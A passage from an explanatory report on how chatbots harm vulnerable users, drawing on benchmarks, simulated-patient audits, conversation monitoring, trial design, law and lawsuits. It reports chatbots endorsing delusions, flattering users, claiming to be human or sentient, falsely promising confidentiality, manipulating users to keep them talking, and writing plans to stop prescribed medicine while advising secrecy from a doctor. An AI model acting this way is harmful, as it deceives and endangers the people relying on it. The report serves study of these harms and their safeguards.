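A model's result for each of the 16 behaviours is the share of its replies that show that behaviour. If a model endorses a delusion in four of its ten replies in one history and three of its six replies in another, its result for that behaviour is 7 out of 16 replies, or 44%.

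The judge disagreed with the majority of human raters about one time in five. Moore and colleagues give its accuracy as 77.9% in their main text, but their appendix lists that figure for a Google model and 79.8% for GPT-5.1. With this much disagreement, small differences between models are unreliable, but some of the differences are very large.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
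|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but progress has not been steady. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better than GPT-4o. Larger models were not reliably safer. When one user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things", GPT-5.4 replied, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset", while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it doesn't have feelings in the human sense.

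The first row of the table is an unfair baseline that makes every newer model look good, because the researchers chose histories in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which produced most of the original replies, scored much lower when it answered the same messages again. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts and memories that the test leaves out, so the test could underestimate how badly a model behaves in a real product.

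Twenty messages is also short for a delusional spiral, so the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of each conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations had 350 earlier messages, so part of the rise may come from differences between long and short conversations. But a separate analysis suggests that length itself matters. After allowing for how often earlier replies had been delusional, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points.

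The new model also can't change the earlier part of the conversation. It might have questioned a delusion at the start, but the test gives it a history in which another chatbot has already agreed with the delusion. DelusionEval is therefore a better measure of how well a model recovers from a bad conversation than of whether it would start one.

A single test of a model cost between $34 and $228, so even a small company could repeat the test before each update to a companion chatbot.

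### Simulated patients

Studying how a whole conversation develops requires someone to reply to the chatbot. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a belief or approve something risky. Each of the 30 resulting characters talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude was told to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. Another model then rated how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

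The researchers compared these ratings with those of 27 clinicians. The correlation between the model and a clinician was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41. The automated ratings were therefore about as good as a single clinician's, but clinicians often disagree about which replies are concerning. This disagreement limits any detector, because nobody can show that the detector is right more often than the clinicians who check it.

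Chatbots behaved worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and their replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Simulated users without a mental health problem received much safer replies, so a company that tests its chatbot only on typical customers could miss the concerning ones. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

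Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the users and done the rating, the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They conclude that favouritism does not explain Claude's lead, but they didn't rescore the other chatbots with GPT-5, so the comparison is incomplete. The senior researcher works for Microsoft, which paid for the clinicians' ratings, though none of the nine chatbots was Microsoft's.

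Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least the next five exchanges. This fits the evidence from real chat logs that a chatbot's earlier messages help to sustain a delusion. It also suggests that detectors should look for the first bad reply instead of waiting for a crisis.

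### Results for newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and the evidence on newer ones comes mainly from their developers. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation and improved in all six areas of a test for users under 18, including emotional reliance and self-harm. The improvement is more meaningful because these tests use difficult conversations based on real ones.

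Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. That may work well for people who use claude.ai, but a company that builds a companion chatbot on one of these models writes its own system prompt. If Jude ran on one of them, Ines would not benefit from the change. DelusionEval and the simulated-patient audit both tested models without the instructions and memory of a finished product, so someone still needs to test Jude as Ines uses it.

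Even a thorough test measures only what a model does. In Google DeepMind's experiments, how often a model used manipulative techniques was a poor guide to how much people's beliefs changed. Tests also tend to find what their designers expect, and standard tests missed a model that had learned to manipulate only 2% of its simulated users. Tests don't show how common a problem is, either. The University of Oxford cautions that the audit deliberately put chatbots under pressure, so its results don't estimate how often concerning conversations happen in ordinary use.

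### Monitoring 1.5 million conversations

Finding out how often something happens requires data from real use. OpenAI says that its tests before release use conversations close to the worst case, while its measurements after release track how common a risk is and how users' behaviour changes. Outsiders see little of the data collected after release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that, apart from a few company reports, little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

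The study of 1.5 million conversations by Sharma and colleagues is the most detailed public example. It covers consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used a tool called Clio, which lets researchers study patterns without reading the conversations themselves. The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. In a check, it kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.
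2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. It also rated conditions such as the user's vulnerability, and looked for signs that harm had actually occurred.
3. The same model wrote a short description of what happened in each relevant conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

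The risk of distorted beliefs is severe when, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact. The last column of the table applies each rate to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
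| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

These averages combine subjects with very different levels of risk. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone like Ines, who talks mostly about her relationships.

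Beliefs were most often at risk because the chatbot agreed with what the user already thought. In one group of conversations, it used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" as it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user. The chatbot invented facts less often. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

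The finding that users gave more thumbs-ups to risky conversations comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when users had done something they appeared to regret, such as sending a message the chatbot had written. Ratings may therefore help a company find messages that users regret sending, but may also lead it to mistake conversations in which users adopted false beliefs for good service.

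The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this happened because the chatbot got worse, because more vulnerable people began leaving ratings, or because people became more willing to confide in it.

The classification's accuracy is hard to judge. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a generous standard on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever the human's rating was below "severe".

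Studying one conversation at a time protects privacy but hides slow changes. If Ines has a hundred conversations with Jude, each mildly discouraging about school, the researchers would count a hundred mild conversations and no severe ones. Someone who regrets a message may also never go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgment that had taken hold, but people whose values have drifted may not notice or mention it.

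### Why most alarms would be false

A company might want to act on individual conversations as well as count them. Suppose 760 conversations in a million involve a severe distortion, the rate Sharma and colleagues reported. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the others (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
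| True cases | 684 | 76 | 760 |
| Other conversations | 9,992 | 989,248 | 999,240 |
| Total | 10,676 | 989,324 | 1,000,000 |

Only 6.4% of the alarms are real, for the same reason that most of a school filter's alerts can be false. The harm from the 9,992 false alarms depends on what an alarm does. They may do little harm if an alarm only makes the chatbot more careful for the next few replies. But if an alarm sends the conversation to an employee, a stranger reads the private messages of almost 10,000 people for no reason.

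Checking each alarm with a second detector that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would leave 616 true cases and only 100 false ones. But two language models may well misclassify the same joke or short story, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

False alarms also make it hard to tell whether a new version of a chatbot is worse. If an update doubled the true cases from 760 to 1,520, the number of alarms would rise by only about 6%, from 10,676 to about 11,353. A popular film about government surveillance might cause a similar rise.

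In principle, a company can correct for false alarms:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the alarm rate is 1.0676%, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the sensitivity is 90%, so the formula gives the correct answer of 760 cases per million. But if the company estimated the false-alarm rate at 1.05%, the formula would give only about 200, missing almost three-quarters of the cases.

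People therefore need to check some conversations by hand. If they read 500 of the conversations the detector flags, they should find about 32 true cases, which is enough to estimate roughly what share of flags are correct. Estimating how many cases the detector misses is much harder, because only about one in 13,000 unflagged conversations is a true case.

### How averages hide harm

Following people for months can show what someone like Ines believed before she met Jude, which tests and monitoring cannot, particularly if researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a lasting benefit to wellbeing. Some participants may still have been affected, even if the average effect was near zero.

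Suppose a chatbot lowers wellbeing by 20 points on a 100-point scale in 2% of users and has no effect on the others. The average falls by 0.4 points. People's scores vary for all sorts of other reasons, and a typical spread might be a standard deviation of 25 points. The number of people needed in each group of a trial is roughly:

15.7 × (standard deviation / average difference)²

The factor of 15.7 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The table shows how the number of participants needed changes if researchers recruit people who are more likely to be affected.

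| Share of participants who are susceptible | Average fall in wellbeing | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 points | About 61,000 |
| 10% | 2 points | About 2,450 |
| 50% | 10 points | About 98 |
| 100% | 20 points | About 25 |

A trial with 1,000 ordinary users in each group would therefore almost certainly miss this harm. It could even seem to show a benefit. If the other 98% of users each gained half a point, the average would rise by 0.09 points even though one user in 50 became much worse off.

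A trial needs far fewer participants if it enrols susceptible people, but researchers have to identify them before it starts. If susceptible people make up 2% of users, finding 50 of them means screening about 2,500, and no questionnaire can yet identify them reliably. The best signs so far are emotional attachment to the chatbot, treating it as an authority and having nobody else to check what it says. Even if only half the people chosen by these signs were susceptible, a trial would need fewer than 200 participants.

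Researchers should also name in advance the groups they will examine. If they look at 20 unrelated groups afterwards, using a 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect by luck alone.

Researchers should choose what to measure based on who is taking part. They could ask Ines every month how sure she is that her classmates dislike her, what would change her mind, how she sleeps and how often she sees anyone outside school. A person with dementia may not remember a conversation, so researchers would have to ask about it soon afterwards and also speak to someone who knows that person well but does not control the device.

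Gordon could serve as his own comparison group if his device offered whole sentences on some days and only single words on others, in random order. Each evening, he could mark any sentences that did not say what he meant. If he complained about his carer only on the single-word days, that would be a reason to look closer, even with one participant. A blinded authorship test could separately check that he can convey facts the device does not know. This design works best for immediate effects, because if months of cheerful suggestions had gradually changed how he talks, the change would carry over into the days without them.

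### A study that combines all three

Suppose the company behind Jude wants to add long-term memory. It could work with independent researchers on a study like this:

1. **Test the finished product.** The researchers run real conversation histories and simulated users through Jude with and without memory, using the system prompt that customers will get. If the version with memory is clearly worse, the company fixes it before anyone uses it.
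2. **Release it at random.** Among users who agree to take part, half get the new memory and half do not. A detector scores conversations in both groups, and people check a random sample of its decisions.
3. **Follow those most likely to be affected.** Researchers invite people in both groups who are strongly attached to Jude or have few other people to talk to. These participants answer questions every month for six months.
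4. **Learn from what the detector missed.** If someone's answers get much worse without any alarm, researchers ask permission to read that person's conversations. With permission, they turn what they find into new tests.

Random assignment in the second step solves part of the false-alarm problem. Both groups use Jude during the same months, so new slang or a popular film should affect their alarms equally, and any difference in alarms is more likely to come from the memory. That difference could still be misleading if memory changed how people wrote without harming them, which is one reason for the monthly questions.

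If Ines took part, the tests might find nothing wrong and the detector might rate all her conversations as mild. Her monthly answers could still show her becoming surer that the girls at school dislike her. Her answers alone would prove little, since she might be having a bad term. But if this happened much more often among teenagers whose AI had memory than among similar teenagers whose AI did not, the researchers would have good evidence that memory was responsible.

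The third step would need about 100 people in each group if half of them were truly susceptible. Many would drop out. Fewer than a third of the people who registered for the Italian study finished its four weekly conversations, and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit about 600 people.

The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The study would link months of intimate conversation to answers about a person's health, a kind of record that Sharma and colleagues avoided by studying single conversations. Removing names is not enough. For DelusionEval, software replaced identifying details and eight researchers then searched the conversations for anything it had missed, but Moore and colleagues still could not reliably anonymise the longer histories and did not release them. Ines's conversations would also contain secrets about her classmates, who never agreed to take part.

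Taking part could change what people write, as it did for Tobias Weinberg when he logged his own messages. Ines might confide less in Jude if she thought her parents could read the results. The researchers would need both Ines and her parents to agree, and a rule that her parents could not see her conversations unless she was in serious danger.

The company could limit the exposure by running the detector on its own computers and giving outside researchers only the scores. But then the researchers could not check whether the detector worked, and would have to trust the company whose product they were studying. A better compromise would let them read volunteers' conversations in a secure facility, without taking copies, and require the company to delete the linked records by a fixed date.

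Relying on volunteers leaves a gap that a larger sample cannot fill. People who believe that someone is watching them are among those a chatbot can harm most, and they are probably the least likely to let strangers read their messages.

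## Safeguards and legal limits

A safeguard helps only if it interferes with the way a system is influencing someone. For example, a label stating that a chatbot is a machine does nothing about flattery if the user already knows it is one. Most safeguards also require the user to give up something, such as privacy or a chatbot's memory of what they said last week. No published trial seems to have compared the main options among vulnerable people, so most of the evidence is indirect.

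### Training and crisis referrals

Training a model to flatter less tackles sycophancy directly and requires nothing of the user. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o in DelusionEval, so companies can clearly reduce the problem. But they change many things between models, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from training against sycophancy. They could also overcorrect and make a model less willing to agree with true statements, as Buchan found. If the girls at school really were bullying Ines, a chatbot that doubted everything she said about them would make things worse.

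Referring people to a crisis line or a doctor addresses the risk that they may be confiding only in the chatbot. Showing a phone number hardly burdens the user, but the chatbot also has to keep giving safe advice as the conversation goes on. In *No license required*, a report by two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI. At first, the characters discouraged the test user from suddenly stopping an antidepressant. Two later supported coming off it under their supervision and wrote a personal plan for reducing the dose. One of those two also told the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's.

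Five conversations with an invented user can't show how often this happens, though other tests have also found that replies get worse in long chats. None of these tests measured whether real people contact anyone after a chatbot refers them.

### Limits on memory and time

Memory can make a chatbot more agreeable and make a companion feel like someone who knows the user. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would stop companion and general-purpose chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the exception is there because a chatbot could miss a warning if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts and it had forgotten them by the next day. But the exception also means the company would keep a record of the most sensitive things a child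 says.

Ines might lose less if she could read and delete Jude's notes about her, but she would have to work out for herself which notes were harmful.

Time limits are easier to write into law, but the current ones are very loose. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take a break every three hours, and JCOTS suggests a reminder every two hours for all users. Ines usually talks to Jude for about an hour, so she would probably never see either reminder. A strict daily limit would affect her, but it could cut her off in the middle of a crisis.

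JCOTS also proposes a "friction-free exit", which would ban designs that make leaving a chat harder than staying. This measure has stronger evidence behind it, because De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking. It would also remove nothing that most users want to keep.

### Asking for the user's view first

Warnings about bias did not protect people's opinions from the influence of a slanted writing assistant. The interface in *Borrowed or kept?* hides suggestions until the user has stated a view. This might work better, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces the shift in opinions.

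The delay also slows the writer down, which may be fine for a school essay but would defeat the purpose of Gordon's device. A step that requires less effort could be used instead. When his daughter asks about his new carer, the device could show "good", "bad" and "something else", then draft sentences only after he chooses one. This would take one extra glance and let him decide the direction of his reply before he sees any wording.

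### Age checks and parental controls

Age checks keep children away from features that adults may choose for themselves, such as romantic role-play. A service can ask for a date of birth, which is easy to fake, or for an identity document. It can also estimate age from a face or from behaviour, but estimates are unreliable near the cutoff. If the errors had a standard deviation of three years, a system with a cutoff of 18 would take about one 16-year-old in four for an adult. Raising the cutoff to 21 would reduce that to about one in 20, but it would also block three in four 19-year-olds until they proved their age another way.

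OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got round the controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Parents who do not know that their teenager uses chatbots will not set up the controls.

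JCOTS recommends that a minor's account start with the strictest settings, which parents could then relax. This would protect children whose parents never open the settings, but only if the account shows the child's real age.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

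1. The system uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
2. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise would not have.
3. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

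Article 5(1)(b) replaces the first condition with the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also drops the requirement to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, explain how it interprets each condition.

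A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intends the manipulation. The guidelines include systems that learn to manipulate because it gets better human feedback, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. Incidental manipulation does not count if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

A regulator can act only if the AI's influence substantially distorts a person's behaviour or is likely enough to do so. A changed belief matters only if it affects what the person does.

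Everyone under 18 counts as a child, so Ines can rely on her age to show vulnerability. Temporary unemployment can also qualify as a vulnerability, but loneliness does not, because anyone can feel lonely. A lonely 40-year-old therefore has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends partly on how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it builds up, and the threshold is lower for children. One example in the guidelines of an app the ban covers is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover an app that uses human-like design to hold people's attention but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

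The table applies the conditions to Jude's appeals to guilt and to a speech device that always offers Gordon something cheerful first.

| Condition | Jude | Gordon's device |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique or exploited vulnerability | Probably met, since the replies use a child's attachment to keep her online | Doubtful, since he can see every suggestion and the device does not target his disability |
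| Distorted behaviour | Arguable, if she stays up late or skips the drama club because of Jude | Arguable, if he accepts sentences he would not have written |
| Significant harm | Uncertain, because the harm may build up slowly and have other causes | Usually not met, except in decisions such as whether to accept a ventilator |

Ines has a reasonable case, because the guidelines specifically mention human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children and lead to anxiety and dependency. But a regulator would have to show that Jude was likely to cause such harm, and Jude's maker could blame her change of school.

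Gordon's case is much weaker. Under the guidelines, a product that disabled people cannot use does not exploit them, because it does not target their disability. A court might treat an overly polite device the same way. The Act protects Gordon from being pushed into a harmful decision, but Article 5 does not require the words spoken in his name to be his own. The code of practice that users and therapists have discussed would come closer to requiring this.

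### What the harm threshold leaves out

Article 5 does not cover manipulation that does little damage, even though the method itself may wrong the person. It also does not clearly cover small harms to many people. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be significant. If Jude kept a million teenagers up for an extra 20 minutes, the company could argue that it had not significantly harmed any of them.

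*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for the Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency even without physical harm. The guidelines already count psychological harm on its own, so the obstacle is the requirement that the harm be "significant".

European consumer law has no such threshold for misleading or aggressive sales practices. It might cover a companion that made Ines feel guilty for cancelling a subscription, but it is less useful when she gives up only her time.

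The EU has since added two bans without a harm threshold to Article 5. They took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company can break these rules if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards are inadequate. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for emotional manipulation, though a manipulative goodbye is harder to identify than a sexual image.

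The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, sees this focus on how relationships are designed as the main new element, since earlier guidance already covered matters such as letting children opt out. The proposal does not define exactly when attachment becomes dependency, and Roeingh notes that it does not expressly address training, which can make a chatbot seem like a friend even if nobody designed it that way. Small companies would also be exempt from monitoring their chatbots after release. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve the proposal.

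### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission's AI Office enforces Article 5 for systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and national authorities enforce it for most others, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would oversee Jude if its maker used another company's model.

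The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, asking about the safety of general-purpose models and the data used to train them. No published decision appears to have applied either manipulation ban to a chatbot.

Regulators have made more use of other laws. Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly over its age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under a separate law on online platforms, over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

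### American laws and regulators

New York and California passed the first American chatbot laws in 2025. By the end of July 2026, JCOTS counted about 100 new bills in 34 states, of which governors had signed 16. Most of the proposals share these provisions:

- The chatbot must disclose at regular intervals that it is not human.
- The company must have a procedure for detecting a crisis and referring the user to help.
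- The chatbot may not pose as a licensed medical professional.
- The company must report on safety, for instance once a year.
- Minors get extra protection from sexual content and manipulative design.

These laws deal better with emergencies than with slow changes in what someone believes. A crisis procedure might help Ines if she mentioned suicide, but it would do nothing if Jude's replies gradually convinced her that her classmates despised her.

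Disclosure has limits too. In November 2026, Phillips asked a Character.AI character whether it was human, and it replied, "Yes, I am" (*The Ticker Tape*). A permanent on-screen label identifying the character as an AI would contradict that reply but would not prevent it.

JCOTS also identifies weaknesses in the drafting. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and no specialist agency exists to clarify them. Long lists of exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots from the laws. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's bill after legislators added exemptions that the industry had requested, including one for video games. Attorneys general, who enforce most of these laws, are often understaffed.

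Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS reviewed four proposals. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and require users to verify their age. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but it would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. Such orders can produce information that outside researchers cannot get, but they do not require companies to change their products.

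### The main lawsuits

Families and state governments have brought many of the most important claims. Apart from the settlement, the table describes allegations that the plaintiffs still have to prove.

| Case | Main claim | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia against Character.AI and Google | A chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| The Raine family against OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide | OpenAI denies responsibility and cites misuse |
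| Kentucky against Character.AI | The company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors | Filed in January 2026 |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | A character posed as a psychiatrist | Filed in May 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI | The company misled people about ChatGPT's clinical expertise | Filed in June 2026 |
| The Habib family against OpenAI | ChatGPT led their 15-year-old son towards suicide | Filed in October 2026 |
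| The Wan family against OpenAI | ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and she died | Filed in October 2026 |

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports OpenAI's defence in the Raine case. No verdict appears to have settled whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths.

The wrongful death lawsuit over Bowen Wan challenges OpenAI's written rules for its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o designed a 25-day schedule for tapering her medication to zero and advised her not to tell her doctor. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, does not let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The family argues that the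 rule on medication should have been equally firm. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

A ban on all medical answers would be too broad, since more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A firm rule against writing a plan to stop a prescribed medicine would be much narrower. It would still affect people who have good reasons to stop and cannot see a doctor, but the chatbot could help them find one or prepare their questions.

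### Protection for brain data

Speech implants create records that existing privacy laws were not written to cover. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data. It would protect the signals from an implant but not a guess about Ines's mood based on what she types to Jude.

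Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that its headset had recorded from a former senator's brain.

UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, calls for explicit consent, and advises against non-therapeutic use in children. The recommendation is not binding, so it gives an implant user little to rely on in court unless a government turns it into law.

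The AI Act's ban on manipulation can also apply to brain devices. The guidelines give the example of a game that reads brain activity through a headset and secretly trains players' brains to reveal bank details. They add that the ban does not cover brain interfaces in general.

All these measures mainly concern who can collect or exploit the signals. They do not ensure that a decoder produces the sentence its user meant.

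### Free speech and disability rights

American companies may argue that chatbot rules violate the First Amendment, which protects speech and the right to listen. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could review this.

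The objection is strong against a law that forbids chatbots to discuss suicide, since that could silence a useful conversation, but weak against a rule that the exit button must work. A ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes is a harder case because it restricts what a chatbot says, though consumer law already restricts misleading sales talk.

Some adults want a flirtatious or flattering companion. JCOTS would make a more restrained version the default and let users with an account choose the flirtatious or flattering one. Adults with intellectual disabilities should have the same choice, with help understanding it if they want.

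Disabled people have another reason to object. The Commission's guidelines describe them as easier to influence because of their impairments, which is not true of Gordon. A company that feared a fine might stop offering some features to disabled customers. The best reply is that Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a disability, not serving disabled people, and the guidelines list several assistive technologies as beneficial.

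General rules could still harm people lawmakers did not consider. Many people who use communication aids type at about 15 words a minute. At that speed, a one-hour limit on chatbot use would allow them about 900 words, which most people can say in six minutes. A ban on reusing a child's past conversations would be worse if it applied to communication aids, because the device could no longer learn the child's own phrases. The KIDS Act would exempt some specialised systems, and lawmakers could explicitly include communication aids. Lawmakers would be more likely to notice such problems if they consulted disabled people, but JCOTS's proposals for involving affected communities mention only young people.

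### Watching people in order to protect them

Mathias Habib was 15 when he died in April 2026. His family says that 23 days earlier, at about two in the morning, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up," his mother said, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). To alert her, OpenAI would have needed to know that he was a child, scan his messages and have a way to reach his parents. Such a system would also have to monitor many others who are in no danger.

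Proving age has a fairly good technical solution. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* describes a requirement for "zero-knowledge" checks on certain social media accounts, and chatbots could use the same method. A trusted body checks someone's date of birth once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. The phone can then prove to a service that its owner is old enough without revealing a name or birth date. In a well-designed system, the trusted body does not learn which service requested the proof.

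Anonymising conversations hides who the person is, but software must still read what they write to detect distress. People may not realise who else can see their conversations. All five Character.AI characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested claimed that conversations were confidential. One wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," although under Character.AI's terms the company collects chats and may share user data with third parties.

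Companies can avoid much of the dilemma by giving some protections to everyone. Less flattery and an easy way to leave would help Ines even if Jude's maker never learned that she was 15 or lonely. When software detects distress, it can first change the chatbot's replies without telling a person.

Alerting someone outside the conversation needs a stronger reason, such as immediate danger to life. When teenagers sign up, the service should tell them what would trigger an alert and who would receive it. It should also let them choose an adult other than a parent to receive alerts, because some children are in danger from a parent.
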